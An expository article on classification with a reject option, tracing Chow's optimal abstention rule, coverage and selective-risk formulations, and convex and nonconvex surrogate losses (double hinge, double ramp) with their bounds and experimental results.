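# Classifiers that can abstain: surrogate losses, deep selective prediction and their reliability under distribution shift

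## When should a classifier decline to answer?

Classification means assigning inputs to a fixed list of classes, such as labelling tissue samples benign or malignant, or card payments honest or fraudulent. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when the input is unclear. A classifier with a reject option can instead return no class and leave the input to a slower but more dependable person or system. "Rejecting" an input and "abstaining" on it mean the same thing.

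The idea of letting a classifier abstain is nearly as old as machine pattern recognition. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, and Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, asked when such a machine should decline to name a character. The same choice arises wherever an error does much more harm than a delay. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, consider tumour diagnosis, where abstaining means further tests and perhaps later treatment. In fraud detection, a system can approve clearly legitimate payments, block highly suspicious ones and send the rest to a human reviewer.

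Abstaining uses up the reviewer's time and discards answers that would often have been right. The theory of when it is worthwhile is short and essentially complete if the probability of each class is known for every input. In practice these probabilities are unknown, so most research is about how to train a classifier that abstains on roughly the right inputs, how to tell which of a neural network's answers to trust, and whether these methods still work when the data change.

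### Chow's rule

With two classes, positive and negative, the posterior η(x) is the true probability that an input x belongs to the positive class. If η(x) = 0.7, 70% of the many inputs that look exactly like x are positive, and no classifier can be right on them more than 70% of the time.

A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, called the rejection cost. If c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five abstentions.

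| Decision on x | Cost if x is positive | Cost if x is negative | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "positive" | 0 | 1 | 1 − η(x) |
| Answer "negative" | 1 | 0 | η(x) |
| Abstain | c | c | c |

The best decision is the one with the smallest expected cost. The classifier should abstain when c is smaller than both η(x) and 1 − η(x), which happens when η(x) lies between c and 1 − c. It should answer "positive" above that band and "negative" below it. At each edge of the band, two decisions tie and either is optimal. Averaged over all inputs, the expected cost of this rule is E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X), c)], the lowest any classifier can achieve.

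The comparison is nearly the same with more classes. Predicting class k has an expected loss of one minus the probability of class k, so the best class to predict is the most probable one. The classifier should abstain exactly when that class has probability below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, as given in Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Bartlett and Wegkamp point out that c is also the highest probability of error that the user will tolerate on a single input.

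The five inputs below illustrate the rule for c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if one of the two classes has a probability of at least 0.8.

| Posterior η(x) | Expected cost of the better answer | Decision | Expected cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | "positive" | 0.03 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | "positive" | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | abstain | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | abstain | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | "negative" | 0.10 |

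The rule's total expected loss is 0.68, compared with 1.03 for answering all five inputs and 1.00 for abstaining on all five. The rule abstains on the input with posterior 0.70, even though the classifier would probably have been right, because a 30% chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for abstaining.

With two classes, abstaining never lowers the expected loss if the penalty c for abstaining is 1/2 or more. The smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x) is the expected loss from predicting the more probable class, and it is at most 1/2. With K classes, the most probable class has probability at least 1/K, so the limit on c rises to 1 − 1/K. For ten digits the limit is 0.9, so abstaining at a penalty of 0.6 can be worthwhile for a digit classifier, though it never is for a two-way diagnosis.

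With two classes, the option to abstain does not improve the best guaranteed risk when c is at least 1/2, even for a classifier that has little training data and is unsure of the posterior. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows this for learners that see n examples whose labels follow, without noise, some unknown function from a given class. The result holds for every such class and every n. Informally, the learner can replace any abstention with a coin flip between the two labels, which has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the learner knows, and this is no more than c.

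Jiang's interest in the question comes from tests of language models that announce a confidence threshold t. A model earns one point for each correct answer, loses t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one, and scores zero when it declines. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Up to a change of scale, this is Chow's cost table with c = 1 − t, so the 1957 analysis of cheque readers applies to these tests unchanged.

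### When errors differ in kind

The cost table gives all errors the same weight, but errors are seldom equally serious in medicine, and they were not quite equally serious in cheque reading. Chow noted in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and he allowed a separate weight for each confusion. The optimal classifier still computes the expected loss of each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the smallest loss.

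For two classes this gives a pair of thresholds, which Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, write out in full. Let e₊ be the cost of calling a positive input negative and e₋ the cost of calling a negative input positive, and let c₊ and c₋ be the costs of abstaining on a positive and on a negative input. Setting the expected cost of each answer equal to that of abstaining gives

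p₋ = c₋ / (e₊ − c₊ + c₋)

p₊ = (e₋ − c₋) / (e₋ − c₋ + c₊).

The classifier answers "negative" when η(x) is below p₋, answers "positive" when it is above p₊, and abstains in between. If both types of error have a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c for either class, then p₋ = c and p₊ = 1 − c.

Suppose that a missed disease incurs a loss of 10, a false alarm a loss of 1, and a referral to a specialist a loss of 0.4 for every patient. The classifier should then abstain when the probability of disease is between p₋ = 0.04 and p₊ = 0.6, an interval that is far from symmetric around 1/2. It refers a patient with a 5% chance of disease to the specialist and gives a positive diagnosis to one with a 65% chance.

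The upper limit on the rejection cost also changes. Abstaining is worthwhile for some posteriors only if c₊/e₊ + c₋/e₋ is below 1. For equal costs, this reduces to the earlier condition c < 1/2. In the medical example, a referral could cost 0.6, more than half the cost of a false alarm, and still be worthwhile for patients whose chance of disease is between 6% and 40%.

### Coverage and selective risk

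Many users cannot name a rejection cost, for example because errors and abstentions come in different physical units (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*). But they often know how many errors they can accept or how many inputs their reviewers can handle. They can express these limits using coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answered inputs. In the five-input example, coverage is 3/5 and selective risk is (0.03 + 0.15 + 0.10)/3, or about 9.3%.

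Chow's 1970 paper relates these quantities to c. Under Chow's rule, every answered input has an error probability of at most c, so the selective risk is also at most c, and usually well below it. The paper also shows that when c is lowered slightly, the newly rejected inputs are those whose error probability was almost exactly c, so a fraction c of them would have been errors. The classifier therefore gives up five answers to avoid two errors at c = 0.4, and twenty to avoid one at c = 0.05. Removing the last few errors takes many abstentions per error, as Chow observed engineers had found in practice.

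The error rate also follows from the rejection rate alone. If R(t) is the share of inputs that the rule rejects at rejection cost t, then the share of all inputs on which it errs at cost c is −∫₀ᶜ t dR(t). Chow recommended the formula because a person has to inspect the data to find errors, whereas a machine can count rejections. In principle, one could therefore measure accuracy without labels. But the formula holds for true posteriors, and applying it to the confidence scores of an overconfident classifier gives an error rate that is too low.

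### Three ways of posing the problem

There are now three natural ways to ask for the best abstaining classifier:

- fix the rejection cost c and minimise the expected cost;
- cap the selective risk and maximise coverage (the "bounded-improvement" model);
- set a floor on coverage and minimise the selective risk (the "bounded-abstention" model).

Franc and colleagues credit Pietraszek (2005) with the models that use a cap and a floor. The same kind of classifier can solve these problems, even though they look different.

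Suppose the five inputs above are the only ones and are equally common. Sorted from easiest to hardest, their error probabilities are 0.03, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. If the selective risk is capped at 10%, the classifier can answer the three easiest, for a risk of about 9.3%. Always answering the fourth as well would raise the risk to 14.5%, but answering it one time in ten brings the risk to exactly 10%, with coverage of 62%. If the user instead requires 70% coverage, the classifier should answer the same three and answer the fourth half the time, for a selective risk of about 12.3%. With a rejection cost of 0.30, answering the fourth input and abstaining on it have the same expected loss, so both of these classifiers are also optimal for that cost and differ only in how often they answer that input.

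Franc and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any non-negative loss, not only the 0–1 loss. Whenever the distribution of inputs and labels is known and an optimum exists, all three problems have an optimal solution of the same form. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, which under the 0–1 loss is the most probable class. It answers if that expected loss is below a threshold, abstains if it is above, and answers with some fixed probability if the two are equal.

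Replacing each answer with the best label for that input doesn't change coverage and cannot raise the selective risk, so the choice of label can be separated from the choice of when to answer. If a classifier answers a hard input while rejecting an equally common easier one, answering the easier one instead lowers the risk at the same coverage. When no such swap remains, the classifier answers inputs below some threshold of difficulty and rejects those above it.

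Part of this was already known. In 1957 Chow found that rejecting inputs whose largest posterior falls below a threshold minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate, and he identified the costs that produce the same threshold. Franc and Prusa later proved, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, that the fixed-cost and capped-risk problems have the same optimal strategies. The 2023 paper adds the coverage floor under general losses and gives conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient.

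The classifier doesn't need the coin flip at the threshold when the expected loss varies smoothly over the inputs, because almost no input then falls exactly on the threshold. But ties can occur with continuous data as well as in the five-input example. Chow's 1970 paper gives an example with two uniform distributions, where every input in the overlap has the same posterior. A plain threshold either answers everything and errs on 1/8 of inputs, or rejects 3/8 of them and never errs. To get a rejection rate between 0 and 3/8, the classifier has to answer only some of the tied inputs.

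The optimal rules for a cost, a cap and a floor share a form, but their thresholds can differ. Under the 10% cap, the classifier sometimes answered an input with a 30% chance of error, because the easy inputs had left room in the average. Setting c = 0.1 instead keeps the risk of every answer to at most 10%, but lowers coverage. The conversion between a cost, a cap and a floor also depends on how common the easy and hard inputs are. Suppose a second input with posterior 0.70 replaces the one with posterior 0.97. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 is still optimal, though its coverage falls from 60% to 40%. The rule tuned to the 10% cap now has a selective risk of about 14%. When the mix of inputs changes in this way, specifying a cost is more reliable than specifying a cap or a floor, at least as long as the posterior for each input stays the same.

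All three problems also pool errors across classes. A diagnostic system could keep its overall error rate below 5% and still miss most cases of a rare disease. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) therefore cap the error rate separately for each of two classes and minimise abstention subject to both caps. Without the option to abstain, a classifier may be unable to meet both caps, because lowering one error rate tends to raise the other.

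### The missing posterior

The discussion so far assumes that η(x) is known. A practitioner has only a finite set of labelled examples, usually no two of them alike, and so cannot simply count how often inputs like x are positive.

One response is to estimate the posterior, for instance by logistic regression, and use the estimate in Chow's rule. The harm from estimation errors depends on where they occur. With c = 0.2, an estimate of 0.99 for a true posterior of 0.90 does no harm, because the classifier should answer "positive" at either value. An estimate of 0.85 for a true posterior of 0.70 makes the classifier answer when it should abstain, which raises the expected loss by 0.10. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors contain errors,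 and proposes a different threshold for each class. The equivalence of the three problems is similarly limited, because it describes the best rule for a known distribution. Kalan and colleagues note that Franc and colleagues did not study how many examples are needed to get close to that rule.

The other response is to skip the posterior and search directly for the classifier with the lowest total cost on the training examples. This requires less information, since Grandvalet and colleagues point out that the optimal decision depends only on where the posterior lies relative to the two thresholds. But the cost of an example is always 0, c or 1, so a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves the total unchanged, and the total jumps when an example crosses a threshold. The slope of the total cost therefore can't guide the search, and finding the exact minimum is usually NP-hard, meaning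 that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bartlett and Wegkamp, and later Grandvalet and colleagues, instead minimised a convex surrogate, a loss without jumps that a computer can minimise efficiently and that still leads to Chow's rule.

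## How does the double hinge loss make rejection learnable?

The usual convex surrogate for two-class problems is the hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) minimise. An SVM computes a score f(x) for each input x and answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The true label y is +1 or −1, so the product z = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z). The loss falls linearly as z grows and reaches zero at z = 1.

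An obvious way to add a reject option is to abstain whenever the score is within some threshold δ of zero. This works only if the size of the score reflects the posterior, and a score that minimises the hinge loss doesn't have this property. For an input with posterior η, a score f between −1 and 1 has the expected hinge loss

η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2η)f.

This is linear in f, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The best score is +1 for every η above 1/2 and −1 for every η below it. An input with posterior 0.51 therefore gets the same score as one with posterior 0.99, and a classifier that thresholds the score must answer both or reject both. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, conclude that no threshold on this score gives Chow's rule.

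### A hinge with a second kink

Bartlett and Wegkamp changed the hinge loss by making it steeper for wrong answers:

- φ(z) = 1 − az when z is below 0;
- φ(z) = 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1;
- φ(z) = 0 when z is 1 or more.

The slope is a = (1 − c)/c. At c = 1/2 it is 1, which gives the ordinary hinge loss. At c = 0.2 it is 4, so the loss rises four times as fast for misclassified examples (z < 0). The name "double hinge" comes from a later paper by Grandvalet and colleagues and refers to the kinks at z = 0 and z = 1.

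For an input with posterior η, the expected loss is now made of four straight pieces. It never rises as the score moves towards −1 from the left, and never falls as the score moves past +1 to the right, so only the two middle pieces matter. Because 1 + a = 1/c, their slopes are

(c − η)/c for scores between −1 and 0,

(1 − c − η)/c for scores between 0 and 1.

If η is below c, both slopes of the expected loss are positive, so the loss is lowest at a score of −1. If η is above 1 − c, both slopes are negative and the loss is lowest at +1. For any η in between, the expected loss falls until the score reaches 0 and then rises. The best score is therefore −1, 0 or +1 exactly when Chow's rule predicts negative, abstains or predicts positive, respectively.

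The input with posterior 0.70 from the earlier example shows where the numbers come from. With c = 0.2:

| Score | Loss if x is positive | Loss if x is negative | Expected surrogate loss | Multiplied by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| +1 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The last column contains the true expected costs of answering "negative", abstaining and answering "positive". This holds for every posterior, since the expected surrogate losses at the three scores are η/c, 1 and (1 − η)/c. So Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss is the original cost table divided by c, with straight lines joining the three entries. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) calls such a match an "embedding" and uses it to build a general method for proving consistency.

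### What an imperfect fit costs

Consistency describes the exact minimiser over all functions, which no one finds from a finite sample. A trained score will be 0.3 or 0.8 where it should be 0 or 1, and one needs to know how much this can raise the true cost. Call the gap between a classifier's expected loss and the lowest possible expected loss its excess. Bartlett and Wegkamp bounded the true excess by a multiple of the surrogate excess. In the form that Yuan and Wegkamp give, for any threshold δ between 0 and 1,

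true excess ≤ c / min(δ, 1 − δ) × surrogate excess.

The multiplier is smallest at δ = 1/2, where it is 2c. The inequality holds for every score function and every data distribution.

The input with posterior 0.70 also shows why the midpoint, 1/2, is the best threshold. Chow's rule abstains on this input when c = 0.2, so answering "positive" has a true excess of 0.1. The expected surrogate loss rises from its minimum at score 0 with slope 0.5. If the threshold is 0.1, a score just above it causes the wrong decision with a surrogate excess of only 0.05. If the threshold is 1/2, the same mistake needs a surrogate excess of 0.25. But a threshold close to 1 makes the classifier abstain on clear inputs whose scores fall slightly short of 1. At the midpoint, the bound for this input is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which equals the true excess, so a multiplier smaller than 0.4 would be too small here.

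The bound helps only if training brings the surrogate loss near its minimum, which requires enough data and a family of functions flexible enough to approximate the three-level score. The double hinge loss equals the ordinary hinge loss plus (1 − 2c)/c times max(0, −z), so Bartlett and Wegkamp could train an SVM on it by solving a convex problem with one quadratic constraint, which general-purpose software can handle.

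### The same loss from logistic regression

Grandvalet and colleagues derived nearly the same loss differently, and theirs also handles unequal costs. They started from logistic regression, which fits a score f by minimising the loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) and estimates the posterior as 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Logistic regression is designed to estimate the posterior accurately over the whole range from 0 to 1, but Chow's rule uses only the two thresholds p₋ and p₊, so accuracy near those two values would be enough.

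The logistic estimate equals p at the score log(p/(1 − p)). For a positive example, the tangent to the logistic loss at that score is the line H(p) − (1 − p)f, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Grandvalet and colleagues drew the tangents at p₋ and p₊, took whichever is higher, and cut the result off at zero:

- positive example: max{H(p₋) − (1 − p₋)f, H(p₊) − (1 − p₊)f, 0};
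- negative example: max{H(p₊) + p₊f, H(p₋) + p₋f, 0}.

The slopes of the tangents place the decisions correctly. On the stretch of scores where the p₋ tangents apply, the expected loss has slope −η(1 − p₋) + (1 − η)p₋, which simplifies to p₋ − η and so changes sign when the posterior η crosses p₋. On the next stretch the slope is p₊ − η. The score that minimizes the expected loss therefore takes one of three values, as before, and the classifier answers or abstains by comparing the score with log(p₋/(1 − p₋)) and log(p₊/(1 − p₊)).

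In the earlier medical example, the posterior thresholds of 0.04 and 0.6 correspond to score thresholds of −3.18 and 0.41. The best score is −4.20 for patients who are almost certainly healthy, −0.90 for those the classifier should refer, and 1.68 for those it should diagnose. Neither the thresholds nor the best scores are symmetric around zero, so a symmetric band around zero would be a poor substitute for the two thresholds.

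With equal costs, the construction gives Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss up to a change of scale, so training finds equivalent scores, but the decision rules differ. Bartlett and Wegkamp's bound favours a threshold halfway between the abstaining score and the answering score, which is 0.5 on their scale. Grandvalet and colleagues put the threshold where the logistic estimate crosses 1 − c, which on the same scale is 0.55 at c = 0.2 but only 0.13 at c = 0.45. The logistic threshold therefore leads to somewhat more rejections when the abstention cost c is low and far fewer when it is high. The two rules agree at c ≈ 0.24.

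### Sparsity and training

Grandvalet and colleagues avoided the logistic loss, which is convex and also leads to Chow's rule, because it does not produce a sparse classifier. An SVM scores a new input with a weighted sum over the training examples, each compared with the input by a similarity function called a kernel. Examples that the SVM classifies correctly by a wide enough margin have zero loss and zero weight, so they can be discarded after training. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example keeps some weight.

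This trade-off is general rather than specific to the logistic loss. Bartlett and Tewari (2007) showed in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* that, for a family of convex losses, sparse solutions do not occur when the score determines the posterior unambiguously. The double hinge loss allows sparse solutions. It can be used to determine on which side of p₋ and p₊ a posterior lies, but Grandvalet and colleagues note that it cannot give consistent estimates of any other value.

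Training again resembles that of an ordinary SVM. Each example gets two slack variables, one for each kink in the loss, which measure how far its score falls short of that kink. Training minimises a weighted sum of the slacks plus a penalty on the size of f. This is a quadratic problem in which each example's weight has a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm starts by guessing which examples sit exactly at a kink and which lie on a straight piece of the loss. This fixes the weights of the examples on straight pieces, and a system of linear equations gives the rest. If an example turns out to be on the wrong piece, the algorithm moves it and solves again. Grandvalet and colleagues proved that this reaches the exact solution after finitely many steps. They also proved that, for suitable kernels and a penalty that shrinks at the right speed, the risk of the learned rule converges to that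 of Chow's rule as the data grow.

### Did it help on real data?

Their experiments were less favourable than the theory. They used four small medical datasets and set c = 0.45, a cost at which the two decision rules for the double hinge differ a lot. The baseline was an SVM trained on the ordinary hinge loss, with a rejection band around zero whose width they chose by cross-validation on the training data. They repeated each comparison on ten random splits, training on 80% of the examples. Each cell below gives the average test loss (multiplied by 100) and, in brackets, the share of inputs rejected.

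| Dataset | Ordinary SVM with tuned band | Double hinge, Bartlett and Wegkamp's threshold | Double hinge, Grandvalet and colleagues' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Wdbc) | 2.9 (0.7%) | 3.5 (3.9%) | 2.9 (1.2%) |
| Liver | 28.9 (3.3%) | 30.9 (34.5%) | 28.8 (7.9%) |
| Thyroid | 4.1 (0.9%) | 4.4 (6.1%) | 3.7 (2.1%) |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 23.7 (7.5%) | 24.7 (24.3%) | 23.1 (6.9%) |

The losses are equivalent given the spread between splits, which was four to five points on the liver data, but the rejection rates differ. On the liver data, Bartlett and Wegkamp's threshold rejected ten times as many inputs as the ordinary SVM did and lowered the error rate among answered inputs from about 28% to 23.5%. Per hundred patients, it made 12 fewer errors, which lowered the total loss by 12, but it rejected 31 more patients, which raised the loss by 14 at 0.45 each. When c is close to 1/2,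 classifiers with very different rejection rates can therefore have almost the same average loss.

The threshold with the best guarantee had the highest average loss on all four datasets, though the differences were not significant. At c = 0.45, the multiplier in the bound is 0.9 for Bartlett and Wegkamp's threshold and about 3.4 for the one Grandvalet and colleagues used. A worst-case bound is evidently a weak guide to choosing between two thresholds on a particular dataset.

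The ordinary SVM's good performance is more surprising, since thresholding its ideal score cannot give Chow's rule. It probably did well because its fitted score was far from the ideal one. With a few hundred examples and a penalty on the size of f, the score changes gradually from one class to the other and keeps some information about the posterior. Grandvalet and colleagues add that equal costs suit the baseline, which then has only one number to tune. Lower rejection costs did not produce a significant gain for the double hinge either. The researchers were still testing whether it would do better with unequal costs and larger training sets, and the paper has no results for those cases.

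### Choosing features with a linear penalty

The experiments above penalised the squared size of f. When features far outnumber examples, it is common to penalise the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead (the ℓ₁ or "lasso" penalty), which sets most of them to exactly zero. The classifier then depends on few features, a different kind of sparsity from that of an SVM, which depends on few examples. *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* (Wegkamp, 2007) combines this penalty with the double hinge loss and proves an oracle inequality, which guarantees that the learned classifier does nearly as well as the best trade-off between accuracy and number of features. The proof requires that the useful features correlate only weakly with each other and with the rest.

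Wegkamp and Yuan (2011), whose paper has the same title as Grandvalet and colleagues', dropped this requirement for part of the theory and sharpened the guarantees. Their training problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve. For each example, it contains a variable that must be at least as large as each of 0, 1 − z and 1 − az, so its smallest allowed value is the double hinge loss.

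The simulations used c = 0.25, with 100 examples and 200 features, only two of which carried information about the class. Over 200 repetitions, the method had a lower excess cost than an ℓ₁-penalised SVM without a reject option. This confirms that abstaining is worthwhile on such data, but it does not separate the effect of the double hinge from that of having any reject option, because the comparison did not include an SVM with a tuned band.

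In another simulation with two-dimensional data, the learned regions for answering and abstaining resembled the optimal ones except where there were no training points. There the classifier abstained, although the optimal rule would have answered. The score was a sum of bell-shaped bumps, and a bump with no data near it probably gets a weight of zero, which leaves the score there at zero, inside the rejection band. Abstaining far from the data may be desirable, but the double hinge loss doesn't guarantee it, since a linear score would grow without limit in the same places.

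### Which other convex losses work?

Yuan and Wegkamp found a simple test for any convex loss φ. Thresholding its minimising score at δ gives Chow's rule if and only if φ has a slope at both δ and −δ, the slope φ′(δ) is negative, and

φ′(δ) / (φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = c.

At the edge of the rejection band, where η = 1 − c, the expected loss should be lowest at the score δ. The slopes contributed by positive and negative examples cancel there, so (1 − c)φ′(δ) = cφ′(−δ), which rearranges to φ′(δ)/(φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = c. For the ordinary hinge loss, this ratio is 1/2 for every δ below 1 and zero for every δ above 1, so it never equals a cost strictly between 0 and 1/2. For the double hinge loss, the ratio is 1/(1 + a) = c at every δ below 1.

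Several familiar losses pass the test with one particular threshold each. In the last column, ε is the surrogate excess.

| Loss | Best score for posterior η | Threshold δ | δ at c = 0.2 | Bound on true excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (1 − z)² | 2η − 1 | 1 − 2c | 0.60 | √ε |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | ½ log((1 − c)/c) | 0.69 | √(2ε) |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | log((1 − c)/c) | 1.39 | √(2ε) |
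| Double hinge | −1, 0 or +1 | any between 0 and 1 | 0.50 is best | 2cε |

The optimal scores for the squared, exponential and logistic losses all increase strictly with the posterior η, so one can recover η from them. If the rejection cost c changes after training, only the threshold has to move. The slope of the double hinge depends on c, so changing the cost requires retraining. Its optimal score also doesn't rank the answered inputs, since posteriors of 0.85 and 0.99 both get +1 at c = 0.2. Users who start from a cap on selective risk or a floor on coverage need to rank inputs by difficulty before they can set a threshold.

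In return, the double hinge has a linear bound, while the other three losses have square-root bounds. Take c = 0.2 and an input with posterior 0.81, which Chow's rule only just answers. Abstaining on it has a true excess of 0.01. Under the squared loss, a score of exactly 0.60 causes this mistake with a surrogate excess of only 0.0004. Under the double hinge with threshold 1/2, the same mistake requires a surrogate excess of at least 0.025. A smooth loss is almost flat around its minimum, so near the edge of the band its value changes very little between answering and abstaining.

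*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021) shows that no loss that is smooth everywhere and strongly curved near a decision point can have a guarantee of better than square-root order, so the square root is not an artefact of Yuan and Wegkamp's proof. Even so, the table does not rank the four losses, because their surrogate excesses are not on a common scale and one loss may be much easier to bring close to its minimum than another. Yuan and Wegkamp also show that the exponent for the smooth losses improves towards 1 when few inputs have posteriors close to c or 1 − c.

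### The slope inside the rejection band

The true cost of an abstention is c anywhere in the band, and a convex surrogate can't reproduce this flat step. With c = 0.2 and a threshold of 1/2, the classifier rejects a positive example whether its score is 0.4 or −0.4, but the double hinge loss is 0.6 at the first score and 2.6 at the second. In *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier*, Manwani, Desai and colleagues (2013) object to this slope and to the loss having no upper limit. A mislabelled example at z = −10 has a double hinge loss of 41, as much as 41 examples with a score of zero, but its true cost is that of five abstentions.

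The slope does no harm in the setting of the consistency proof, where the score can be zero on every ambiguous input and the slopes for positive and negative examples balance out. The objection is stronger for restricted families of functions. A linear score is zero only along a single line or plane, so it has to vary across a wide ambiguous region. The double hinge loss then changes with the score, while the true cost stays at c.

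Manwani and colleagues replaced the convex loss with a sum of two ramps, each of which is flat, then sloping, then flat again. With [u]₊ short for max(0, u), the double ramp loss is

(c/μ)·([μ + ρ − z]₊ − [ρ − μ² − z]₊) + ((1 − c)/μ)·([μ − ρ − z]₊ − [−ρ − μ² − z]₊).

The algorithm learns ρ, the half-width of the rejection band, together with the score. The parameter μ, between 0 and 1, sets how gradual the ramps are. For c = 0.2, ρ = 2 and μ = 1, the loss is 0 when z is above 3, 0.4 when z is between −1 and 1, and 2 when z is below −3. The values 0.4 and 2 are double the true costs of an abstention (0.2) and an error (1). As μ shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches the true cost, including its jumps.

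However, the loss is no longer convex, though it can still be written as one convex function minus another. At each step, the training algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current solution and solves the resulting convex problem. The objective of this problem is never below the real one and equals it at the current solution, so the real objective can't increase from step to step. The algorithm may still stop at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

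Manwani and colleagues compared the double ramp with the double hinge of Grandvalet and colleagues on two synthetic and two real datasets, for ten rejection costs c from 0.05 to 0.5. The double ramp's clearest gain was on synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped, where both methods used linear scores. At c = 0.2, the double ramp had an average cost of 0.155 and rejected 43% of inputs, while the double hinge had an average cost of 0.17 and rejected 73%. At c = 0.5, the gap was much larger, 0.136 against 0.297, but neither method rejected anything, so this gap cannot come from the treatment of the rejection band. It suggests that much of the double ramp's benefit on this dataset came from the upper limit on its loss, which reduces the influence of wrong labels.

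Results on the other datasets are mixed. On a set of radar signals at c = 0.1, the double ramp had a cost of 0.027 and rejected 9% of inputs, compared with 0.047 and 43% for the double hinge, but at c = 0.2 the double hinge was slightly ahead. On the second synthetic dataset, the double hinge had the lower cost at several values of c. The paper concludes that the double ramp always rejects less, but its tables contradict this. On voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease at c = 0.2, the double ramp rejected 38% of inputs and the double hinge 30%, although the double ramp had the lower cost.

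The 2013 paper did not prove that minimising the double ramp loss leads to Chow's rule. Shah and Manwani (2019) proved this in *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming*. The lowest expected loss is (1 + μ)η for answering "negative", (1 + μ)c for abstaining and (1 + μ)(1 − η) for answering "positive", so the losses are again proportional to the expected costs of the three choices. They also proved that the true excess is never larger than the surrogate excess. With an ℓ₁ penalty, each step of their algorithm is a linear program.

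In tests on five public datasets, the double ramp had lower costs than the double hinge on the Parkinson's and heart-disease data. Costs were comparable on the other three, where the double ramp needed far fewer training examples to express the classifier. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random, the double ramp did better at high rejection costs. The differences are modest, the datasets are small, and the researchers who proposed the double ramp ran the tests.

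Convexity matters less when the score comes from a neural network, because the training problem is then not convex in the network's weights, whatever the loss. *RISAN* (2021) trains deep networks with a double sigmoid loss and lets the width of the rejection band vary between inputs. The double sigmoid loss is a smooth relative of the double ramp loss and has its own consistency proof.

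## Does the rejector need to be a separate function?

The methods in the previous section all use one score both to pick the label and to decide whether to abstain. If training can choose among all functions, one score is enough. The sign of h(x) = η(x) − 1/2 gives the more probable class, and Chow's rule abstains exactly when |h(x)| is at most 1/2 − c.

In practice, training searches a limited family of functions, such as linear ones, and the function that best separates the classes may be a poor guide to which inputs are hard. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri therefore proposed in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that two functions be learned, each from its own family. The predictor h assigns a label, and the classifier outputs that label if the rejector's value r(x) is above zero and abstains otherwise.

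### An example on a line

Their motivating example has one-dimensional inputs, with the hard ones all at one end, away from the boundary between the classes. For a numerical version, suppose there are 100 inputs at each of x = 1, 2 and 3. Those at 1 are half positive and half negative, those at 2 are all negative and those at 3 are all positive. The rejection cost c is 0.2.

A linear score crosses zero at one point, so the rule "abstain when |h(x)| is small" rejects a band centred on that point. If the band contains x = 1 but not x = 2, then x = 2 and x = 3 lie on the same side of it and get the same label.

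| Rule | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything, boundary at 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Band around the boundary, covering only x = 1 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Band around the boundary, covering x = 1 and 2 | 0 | 200 | 40 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| h(x) = x − 2.5 with separate rejector r(x) = x − 1.5 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The separate rejector halves the lowest cost that a band can reach. With the boundary at 2.5, the linear score is largest in absolute value at x = 1, where the two labels are equally likely. The posterior avoids this problem because it is 0.5 there. A quadratic score with the values 0, −1 and 1 at the three inputs also avoids it and achieves the same cost of 20 as the separate rejector. So the example is an argument against thresholding a score from too small a family, and one can enlarge the predictor's family instead of adding a rejector.

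A classifier can also give abstention its own score and abstain when that score is higher than both class scores. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, show that this can fail too. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a disc. One straight line separates inputs for which both classes are equally likely from inputs with a clear class, and a second line separates the clear inputs by class. With linear class scores f₁ and −f₁ and a linear abstention score f₂, the classifier abstains where f₂(x) ≥ |f₁(x)|. This region is a wedge, but the correct region is everything on one side of the first line. The failure depends on their requirement that every weight vector have length one. If f₁ could shrink towards zero, the wedge would widen until it almost matched the correct region.

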